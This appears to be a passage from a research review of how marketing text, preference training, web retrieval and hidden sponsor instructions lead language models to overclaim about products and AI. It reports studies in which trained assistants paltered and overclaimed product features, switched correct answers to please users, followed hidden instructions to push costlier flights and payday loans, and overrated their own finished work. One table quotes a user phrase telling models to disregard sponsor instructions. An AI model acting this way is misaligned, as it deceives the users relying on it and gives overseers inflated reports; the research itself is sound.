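Preference data often comes from people, who are not very good at spotting errors in a confident answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of paid raters to score answers for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors in them. The tasks were summarising news, explaining how to do things and writing appealing product descriptions. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

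In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. They then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The raters had missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68 out of a maximum of 1. Hosking and colleagues point out that an assertive tone may raise quality ratings, but a good answer may also sound more assertive.

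Suppose a rater compares two answers to the teacher's question about the AI detector: "It is 98 percent accurate" and "The company advertises 98 percent, but I don't know of an independent test." A rater who doesn't look up the figure may prefer the first answer because it is direct. Enough judgments like this would train the model to repeat sellers' figures without attributing them.

It is less clear whether training on human feedback has made real chatbots more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which had this training, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

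### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training that rewards a customer's immediate satisfaction, using a simulated online shop with three options for each purchase. The customer could see the prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant could also see a list of each product's features, though some entries were missing.

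The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature and recorded what the assistant claimed about it. The results below are for Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning on customer feedback.

| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
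| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, the model overclaimed in most cases where the honest answer would have been "no" or "I don't know". Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. Those beliefs were still reasonably accurate, but the models' statements to customers depended on them much less than before.

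The team also had another language model look for four kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 percent, unverified claims by 55.6 percent, empty rhetoric by 39.8 percent and vague "weasel words" by 26.8 percent. The increases were only 8 to 10 percent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants played 100 different roles.

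Paltering also did more damage after the training. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from 1, for the cheapest product that met the customer's need, down to −1, for a product that didn't meet it. Buying nothing scored 0. Paltering lowered the score by an average of 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after it.

The researchers gave the assistant the facts about these products, so marketing text can't have misinformed it about them, but may have influenced its wording. When one customer wanted an OLED television, the trained model said that two sets with no listed screen type could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which is how sales copy describes OLED screens.

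A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and gave the feedback, according to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper that describes the training. The trained models were small and learned a single commercial task, while developers train major chatbots on a far wider mix. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce overclaiming, but not how much of the overclaiming in today's chatbots comes from it.

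The earlier paper also found that training made the purchases better instead of worse when the simulated customer learned, before giving feedback, whether the purchase had met their needs. This helps to explain the worse purchases, since those customers had rated the advice before they could know whether it was good.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more persuasive if its examples are persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy texts, to stop it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. After each stage, they tested how well the model changed people's views on ten political issues, with 835 participants in total. Training on persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Preference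 optimization then added only 0.03, which wasn't statistically significant. A developer who used sales copy as example answers might therefore get a more persuasive assistant without preference optimization.

### What happens to a claim learned in pretraining

Post-training also makes models more confident in the answers they already favour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 open models from different stages of training. They measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of each model's first and second choices. Post-training made this value 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points.

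This could matter a great deal for a disputed product claim. Suppose that after pretraining, a model has a 70 percent probability of giving the vendor's figure for the AI detector and a 30 percent probability of giving the tester's, or odds of 7 to 3. Doubling the vendor's lead in log-odds squares the odds, to 49 to 9, and raises the probability of the vendor's figure to 84 percent. If the lead grows fivefold, the probability rises to about 99 percent, though the model has learned nothing new about the detector.

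Yao and colleagues also tested a form of source discount by including someone's suggested answer in the prompt. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training increased the discount for the stranger in every family of models, but the discount remained small. Because the suggestions were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure how much models discount sources during pretraining.

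Post-training had a larger effect on how models responded to disagreement. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while post-trained models abandoned them more often. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly. A teacher who had seen the 98 percent figure in an advertisement might therefore lead a chatbot to replace the correct figure with the advertised one.

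### Promotional style and the preference for AI

Researchers haven't settled which stage of training is responsible for chatbots' promotional style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes their frequent use of sentences of the form "It is not X, it is Y" partly to the large amount of copywriting on the web, where such sentences are common. But it also cites research on words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", which found no evidence that the raw training data was responsible. The results of that research were consistent with a role for human feedback but didn't confirm one.

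The same uncertainty applies to chatbots' tendency to favour AI in their advice and numerical estimates, which Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) document in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They suggest several possible causes but don't test them: public writing often links AI with growth and innovation, developers tell their models that they are AI assistants, and preference optimization may reward answers that sound ambitious.

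Trabelsi and colleagues report that *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), a paper then under review, found that models recommend AI more often when a question contains superlatives or refers to the present. Their own questions did both, as in "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", so the wording may account for some of the AI recommendations they counted.

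## Marketing text that a model reads while it answers

A chatbot that searches the web or reads a supplied document can repeat a seller's claim that was never in its training data. In one experiment, all 22 models rated cancer treatments as more beneficial when the description of the trial contained spin, and the spin swayed them more than it did human experts. Models tend to prefer reputable sources when documents conflict, but repeating a claim can override that preference. Telling a model to be unbiased has little effect, but specific instructions, such as to check for spin first or to pick the cheapest flight, work much better.

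### Why an audit can't tell the two routes apart

Suppose the teacher asks how accurate the AI detector is and the chatbot answers "98 percent." The model may have learned that figure in pretraining, or the chatbot may have searched the web just before answering and copied the number from the seller's page.

In the second case, software sends a query to a search engine and places the text of the top results in the prompt, next to the teacher's question. The model then writes an answer based on all of that text. Its weights don't change, and the product need not have appeared in its training data. A sales page in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the advertised figure.

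The remedies also differ, because the chatbot would still find the seller's page through search even if a developer removed every advertisement from the pretraining data. Search can also make answers more accurate, for example when the chatbot finds the FTC's case against Workado.

An audit of a chatbot with web search therefore measures the combined effect of the model's training and the pages it retrieves. If the answers overclaim, the audit alone can't show that the training data is the cause. Asking the same questions with search turned off would remove the retrieved pages, but not any instructions that the company running the chatbot has added to the prompt.

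### Spin in cancer research

To measure the effect of reading alone, researchers need documents about products that the model knows nothing about. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nearly met this requirement with 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. In every trial, the treatment had made no significant difference to the main outcomes, but the original abstract overstated its benefits. For an earlier study of human experts, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, at about the same length, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A."

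One trial compared two drugs for advanced breast cancer. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B," while the rewritten abstract concluded that treatment A was "not more effective."

Yun and colleagues first asked the 22 models whether each abstract contained spin. The models were right 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97 percent, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Models built for medicine did no better than general-purpose models.

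The researchers then asked the models to answer five questions about each abstract on a scale from 0 to 10: how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, how interested the model was in reading the full article, and how interesting another trial would be. Human experts had answered the same questions in the earlier study. Spin raised the experts' ratings of benefit by an average of 0.71 points and the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points. Every model's rating rose more than the experts' did.

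Even the models that detected spin more than 80 percent of the time reacted to it more strongly than the experts did. The same could happen with advertisements.

The two versions of an abstract differed in content as well as tone. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten version added the death rates, which were slightly higher with treatment A, and left out a secondary outcome that had looked better with it. Some increase in the ratings is reasonable when an abstract gives more favourable information, but the experts' ratings of the same abstracts changed far less.

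#### Spin in plain-language summaries

People without medical training often ask chatbots to explain research in simple words. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level, then had three models answer the five questions using only the rewrites. These three models rated benefit higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B.

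These gaps are similar to those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text didn't remove the spin, though it's unclear whether it added any. No people rated the summaries, so the experiment can't show how much they would mislead a patient.

#### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the models more sceptical. They also repeated the whole experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The table shows how much spin raised the average rating of benefit.

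| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Other medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Question, with a correct label saying whether the abstract contains spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Question, with the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Request to check for spin and then answer, in one prompt | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Asking for both steps at once worked best on the cancer abstracts, where it removed about two-thirds of the effect. It worked less well on the second set of abstracts, where only a correct label roughly halved the effect, and a chatbot on the open web has nobody to supply one. The models' own labels didn't help at all on the second set, probably because the models detected spin there with only 60 percent accuracy.

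The effect may have been smaller in the second experiment because GPT-4o left some spin in the "neutral" abstracts it rewrote, which would have made the two versions more alike.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may be harder to sway, but wording still seems to matter in a related task. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) tested whether three models give different advice when a prompt describes the same odds as a gain or as a loss, as in "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die." The change of wording altered the recommendation in 34 percent of cases. Asking the models to resist such framing lowered this to 23 percent.

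Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form before the models saw them lowered the rate at which framing changed their advice to 7 percent, about the same as when the researchers repeated a prompt with the same framing. Something similar might work for product claims. Software could reduce a sales page to a plain record of what the company measured, what kind of text it tested on, and who ran the test, and give the model only that record. The record would still contain the seller's figure, but not the persuasive writing around it.

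### Summaries of product reviews

A model can also distort a text that had no spin. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise customer reviews and news interviews, then compared whether each original and its summary were positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed in 26 percent of cases.

That figure is the average for both kinds of text. For the product reviews alone, the average is about 22 percent across six models, based on results that Alessa and colleagues gave in an early version of the paper and in their replies to reviewers. The rate was 14.5 percent for Llama 3 8B and 26.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B, which is newer and larger, so newer models don't necessarily do better.

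*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the early version of the study, breaks down the changes by direction for four of the models. Those changes are not mostly toward the positive, although news coverage of the study emphasised summaries that were too positive. The table totals the early version's figures for product reviews.

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative |
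|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. These results are evidence that models don't generally turn whatever they read into sales copy.

Some of the changes may be classification errors. GPT-4o Mini classified the texts, and its judgments matched the customers' star ratings in 92 percent of the 500 reviews checked. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would have changed the tone less often. Alessa and colleagues accepted this, but replied that companies use models to summarise more reviews than any human staff could handle.

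#### The effect on buyers

The researchers also tested whether such changes affect what people buy. They showed 70 people either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

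UC San Diego's account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says customers were 32 percent more likely to buy. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60 percent more likely. But the researchers deliberately picked cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, which happened to about 4 percent of product reviews in the early version of the paper. If each such summary raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be about 1.3 points (0.04 × 32), and the many summaries that were too negative might cancel it out.

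#### Eighteen attempted fixes

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the summaries more faithful, and none worked for every model and task. For Llama 3 8B, the best method on product reviews made negative words less likely to appear. It reduced changes in tone only from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, while the share of summaries that gave too much weight to the beginning of the review rose from 7 to 18 percent. Suppressing negative words could also remove the complaints that a buyer most needs to see.

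Instructing the same model to be an unbiased summariser slightly increased the rate of tone changes, to 15.2 percent, and raised the share of summaries that relied too much on the beginning of the source text to 23 percent. Relying on the beginning could matter for marketing text because the seller decides what goes at the top of the page.

### Which source a model prefers

Web searches usually return several pages, so the model's answer also depends on which pages it favours. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers and asked them to choose the better item in each pair. The two items had essentially the same content but different named sources, so a model that judged only the content would have chosen each source about equally often. Several models strongly preferred some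 sources to others, and the larger models usually had stronger preferences.

Some of these preferences were sensible. One model chose products from Best Buy, an electronics chain, 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent of the time for groceries. Others were harder to defend, such as a model's preference for news sources with fewer followers.

The preferences also affected choices between real articles. Khan and colleagues took news stories about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and swapped the outlets' names. The models' choices shifted noticeably towards stories labelled with the outlets they preferred. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

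Concrete instructions were more effective. When GPT-4.1 Nano had to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, it picked the cheapest seller 48 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time when told to prioritise price.

To find the origin of these preferences, Khan and colleagues counted how often each news outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets. The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News ranked low despite high counts, while CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low counts. Two models with the same base model but different post-training also had markedly different preferences. How often the training data mentions sources therefore doesn't by itself explain how a model treats the sources it reads, and later training can change that treatment.

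#### When the documents disagree

The sources in those pairs gave essentially the same account. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models on pairs of documents that contradict each other on a fact, such as the budget of an event. The researchers invented the sources as well as the people, products and other things described, so the models had no earlier knowledge of either.

The models generally favored claims from government agencies most, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. All 13 favored claims with a named source over claims marked as having no source. They also tended to favor claims from newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

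This ranking should help the teacher, because a government agency reported the lower figure for the AI detector. But the models could switch to preferring a less credible source when its claim appeared more than once. If a search returned the FTC's notice and five pages repeating the seller's 98 percent, a model might favor the seller's figure. The researchers' training method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preferences between sources.

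Even when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered," most of the models still chose one of the two conflicting claims more than half the time, although they had too little information to know which was right. A chatbot that behaved this way would give the teacher one accuracy figure without mentioning that another source disagreed.

The four main types of source in the experiment didn't include a company describing its own product, so it's unclear where models would rank one. A company is an institution with a name and often a large following, all of which seemed to help a source, but it also has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

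### Pages written for AI search

Some marketers now write pages so that AI search tools will find and quote them, a practice often called generative engine optimization. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites research in which models shifted their choices towards products described as "best-selling" or "most popular." Any seller can add such words to a page, and even when true, they are weak evidence of how well a product works.

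Sellers could also exploit repetition. Deduplication removes most reprints of a press release from pretraining data, but a search tool may not filter them out. If it retrieves five reprints, the same claim enters the prompt five times. In *Whose Facts Win?*, this kind of repetition reversed the models' preferences.

A third possibility is to imitate a trusted source. Khan and colleagues found that models often recognised a source by how closely a label resembled its usual name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time when given its full name, but only 53 percent of the time when given its handle on X, "@apfactcheck." They warn that someone could exploit this by giving an unreliable source a name similar to a reputable source's.

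In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model the competing options directly. A real seller must first compete with others to get a page into the search results. The experiments show how wording, repetition and names can affect a model once it has the text, but not how often sellers get their text to the model.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

The company that runs a chatbot can also influence its answers directly, through instructions that users don't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI.

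The hidden instructions told each model that it was a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines, and gently encouraged it to favour those airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's flight on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, with rates from 17 percent for Phi-4 Mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5 9B. That average is based on GPT-4o's classification of the answers. Two other classifiers gave rates of 65 and 71 percent for the same answers.

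The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| Added to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
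| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a comparison table worked best, but it included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the experiment doesn't show what a table would do on its own. In the open models, the instruction worked almost as well without the table. Choosing a flight was also easy because the user could ask for the lowest price. The teacher has no such rule for choosing between AI detectors if every seller advertises 98 percent accuracy, and a table of advertised figures would only repeat the sellers' claims.

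Changing the company's instructions helped less. When the researchers told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 percent.

The results were worse when the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Such a user may need a loan quickly and have little chance to compare offers.

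Some advertising in chatbots doesn't use hidden instructions. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and said they would be clearly labelled and separate from the chatbot's answer, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). An advertisement next to an answer may influence the user, but it needn't change what the model writes.

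## What tests of model answers show

No published study appears to have asked language models how well named products work and compared the answers with independent measurements, but researchers have tested related questions. When asked for the best fields to study or start a business in, models usually put AI first. They overestimate pay in AI jobs more than in similar jobs outside AI. They also overestimate their own success at tasks, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. None of these tests shows that marketing text is the cause, and some results suggest a bias against technology instead. For example, models from 2024 expressed less trust in algorithms than in human experts.

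### Advice, salaries and degrees in AI

In the revised version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues report three experiments testing whether 11 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, favour AI as a field. These experiments differ from those in the January 2026 version. The models couldn't search the web, so their answers came from training.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model 100 questions about investments, study, careers and startups, such as "Name the five strongest job roles these days." AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it usually came first. It was in 99 percent of the lists about study and startups, 61 percent of those about careers and 41 percent of those about investments.

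Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, so the researchers call this result "prominence" rather than bias. The superlatives in the questions may also have raised AI's share, and two-fifths of the startup questions were requests for software ideas, where AI is an obvious suggestion.

#### Estimating salaries

The second experiment compared the models' answers with US government records of jobs for which employers had sought H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. A language model labeled each job title as AI or non-AI, and a human expert who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 95 percent of them.

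The researchers then grouped AI jobs with non-AI jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and kept equal numbers of each in every group. This gave them 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 others. Each model saw a job's title, occupation, location, industry and number of positions, and estimated the yearly salary. The signed error, as a percentage, was

100 × (estimate − recorded wage) / recorded wage.

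The table works through two matched jobs with invented figures, chosen to resemble the average results.

| Job title | Recorded wage | Model's estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120,000 | $124,200 | +3.5% |
| Machine learning engineer | $123,000 | $136,500 | +11.0% |

The AI job does pay more, and the test doesn't penalize the model for estimating a higher salary for it. The model counts as favouring AI only because it overestimates the AI salary by a larger percentage than the other salary.

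On average, the models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0 percent and the matched non-AI salaries by 3.5 percent. The gap was positive for all 11 models and ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

To test whether job titles affected the models' salary estimates, the researchers swapped the titles in 495 pairs of matched jobs and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 percent. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more, so the models overestimated their relative pay by about 7 percent (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073). The swap replaced the whole title, so words unrelated to AI may have contributed to the increase.

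The comparison is weak because the recorded figure is the prevailing wage, the standard pay for an occupation in an area, while the prompt asked for the salary of the position. If employers pay AI specialists further above the standard rate than they pay other staff, an accurate estimate of an AI salary would look like an overestimate. This could explain some or all of the gap, but it wouldn't change the finding that an AI title raises the estimate.

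#### Estimating degrees

The models might overestimate anything to do with technology, not just AI, so the third experiment compared AI degree programmes only with 15 neighbouring kinds of computing programme, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models estimated how many degrees or certificates a programme had awarded in a given year. They received a description of the programme, the institution's type, size and location, and the previous year's number.

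Many programmes had awarded none, so the researchers added one to both the estimate and the true count before dividing the first by the second. An estimate of 11 for a programme that had awarded 8 gives 12 / 9, or 1.33. This ratio was 28 percent higher for AI programmes than for matched computing programmes (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 46 percent). Compared with computer science programmes alone, it was 39 percent higher. These gaps are relative, so they could also arise if the models underestimated both kinds of programme but underestimated AI programmes less.

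Some of the gap comes from new programmes, which are hard to predict and more common in AI. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the gap fell to 15 percent and was only just distinguishable from zero. The gap also ranged from 7 percent for Qwen3.6-27B to 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and wasn't statistically significant for five of the 11 models.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that models favor AI as a field. They provide little evidence on whether models overclaim for AI products, because a high estimate of a machine learning engineer's pay isn't a claim that an AI detector works. The experiments also didn't test the source of this bias, which a model could acquire from news coverage without being trained on any marketing text.

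### Trust in algorithms and in human experts

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, studied a question closer to the teacher's: whether models rate a computer as able to do a job as well as a person. They got opposite answers depending on how they asked.

In mid-2024, researchers had eight models rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. When the researchers replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent," meaning a system built on a language model, the models rated the agent even lower than the algorithm. Models with a general bias towards AI would not produce these ratings.

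In the second test, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model then bet $100 on one of them. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models chose the algorithm more often than the human in all six tasks. When the task was to predict students' performance, they chose it 70 percent of the time. When the human was better, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68 percent of the time.

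This second result resembles overclaiming because the models favoured an algorithm over a person with a better record. It mostly disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models usually bet on the better predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms wasn't quite statistically significant.

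The newer models' stated trust had also changed. They rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse, although for five of the six models the average ratings were about equal. Bo and colleagues suggest that training data may have changed as people came to view AI more favourably, or that the models reason better. Algorithms also improved between 2024 and 2026, so higher trust in them may be partly justified.

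Models also differ in how favourably they rate AI research. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score the quality of research articles. Gemma 3 27B gave machine learning research relatively higher scores than GPT-OSS-120B did. At least one model must be biased, but the comparison can't show which.

### Predicting how well AI performs

The study closest to a direct test of claims about AI performance is *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, by Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025). They collected 2,290 published test scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. Other models then read a description of each test, without its name or any results, and predicted the score.

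GPT-5's score predictions were off by about 15 points on average. Predicting the average score every time would have given an error of 21 to 23 points, and seven PhD students who tried a small sample were off by about 20. GPT-5 was equally accurate on scores published after its training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

Park and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. A model that predicted one score 15 points too high and another 15 points too low would have an average error of 15 points, though its average signed error would be zero. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 overestimated GPT-4, underestimated it or did neither. The study also used academic benchmarks, not products that a school or hospital might buy.

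#### Models' estimates of their own success

Several studies tested whether models overestimate or underestimate themselves by asking them to predict their own results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate.

Newer models do the same on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, predicted a success rate 13 to 15 points too high. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, was 38 to 41 points too high. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models to score programs they had written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both rated their work about 20 points too high on average. In one especially bad case, two models recognised that the work had gone poorly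 and guessed scores of around 70 percent, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5 percent. The largest gap in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) was 55 points, for a Gemini model that predicted 77 percent success and achieved 22 percent.

These are overestimates of AI performance, and they matter to users when a chatbot reports that it has finished a job. But they are weak evidence about the effect of marketing text. A company writes most of its advertising for a model after training it, so the model can have read little of that advertising, although it may have read a lot about earlier models. The studies also didn't compare the models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about people or ordinary software. If models are equally optimistic about those, the cause must be more general than AI marketing.

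There are signs that models overestimate effects in general. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they tend to overestimate how much interventions change people's behaviour, a subject on which companies have little to sell. One possible reason is publication bias, since a model trained mostly on successful experiments will predict large effects. But in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), a model's estimates were too high for some interventions and too low for others.

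#### Estimates that look too low

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found that some of the strongest current models seem to do the opposite of overclaiming. Three models proposed and tested changes to machine learning programs. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted how much each of 269 changes had raised or lowered the program's score.

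All five models tended to underestimate the size of the changes. For a large improvement of two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 on average and the worst about 0.5. Half of the proposals were meant to make the program worse, and the models underestimated harmful changes too, so the pattern isn't pessimism about AI.

Guessing close to zero is also sensible for a forecaster who isn't sure which ideas will work. Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61 for every 1.0 that the actual change rose, and they explained 49 percent of the variation in outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had explained the same share, its predictions would have risen by 0.49. By that standard, Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too far from zero.

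Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Together with the studies of overconfidence, this suggests that models misjudge whether they will succeed at a task but do not favor their own ideas.

### Answers that lag behind the technology

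Old training data can make a model underclaim. People often use a model for a year or more after its training data ends, and AI products may improve a lot in that time.

Suppose a model learned that a legal research tool hallucinated on 33 percent of difficult questions in 2024, as Westlaw's did. If the current version hallucinates on 10 percent (a hypothetical figure) and the model repeats the old result, it puts the tool's accuracy at 67 percent instead of 90. That is a signed error of −23 percentage points, even though the model's source was an independent test.

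No published study appears to have measured how often models understate current AI for this reason, and the existing evidence concerns facts in general. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six open models on facts that change over time. Llama 2, whose data ended in September 2022, gave the most outdated answers and the most made-up ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers used newer text in the later stages of training. A model may therefore know about a recent product but still judge it by what it learned about older ones.

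Errors from old data and marketing text can also cancel out. If advertisements led a model to overestimate a detector's accuracy by 15 points, and a later version of the detector became 15 points more accurate, the model's answer would now be correct, and auditors would miss the effect of the marketing text. A model that appears to understate a product's performance today may have overstated the performance of the version described in its training data.

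### A preference for model-written descriptions

The phrase "AI–AI bias" refers to the finding that models prefer ordinary products when another model has written the description, not to a preference for AI products. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 109 products from a shopping website and had GPT-4 reduce each seller's description to a plain list of features. Five models then wrote new descriptions from these lists. The same five models chose between the human and model-written descriptions of each product, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers ran similar tests on scientific abstracts and film summaries.

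The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the model-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

For products, people mostly preferred the human text, which suggests that the models didn't prefer GPT-4's descriptions just because they were better. The figures for people are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item.

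In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found no clear sign that models recognise and favour their own style. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the quality of the writer and the habits of the chooser would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Żatuchin estimates that the data would probably have revealed a preference of about 4 points or more. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

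The order of the two descriptions also had a large effect. Where the records allowed a check, order determined the choice for a median of 40 percent of items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this effect pulls the results towards 50 percent and may hide part of the models' preference.

One possible explanation is that models favor advertising copy more than people do. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an early version of the paper, lists two prompts for writing the product descriptions, one of which asked for "an advertising description" and added, "Make it attractive to buyers." But the human descriptions came from a shopping website, so their writers were presumably trying to sell too. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for sales language from a preference for the smooth style of chatbots.

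Sellers have an incentive to have a chatbot write their product pages. According to Laurito and colleagues, sellers who can't or won't pay for this help could lose business if buyers rely on AI assistants.

### Which brands models recommend

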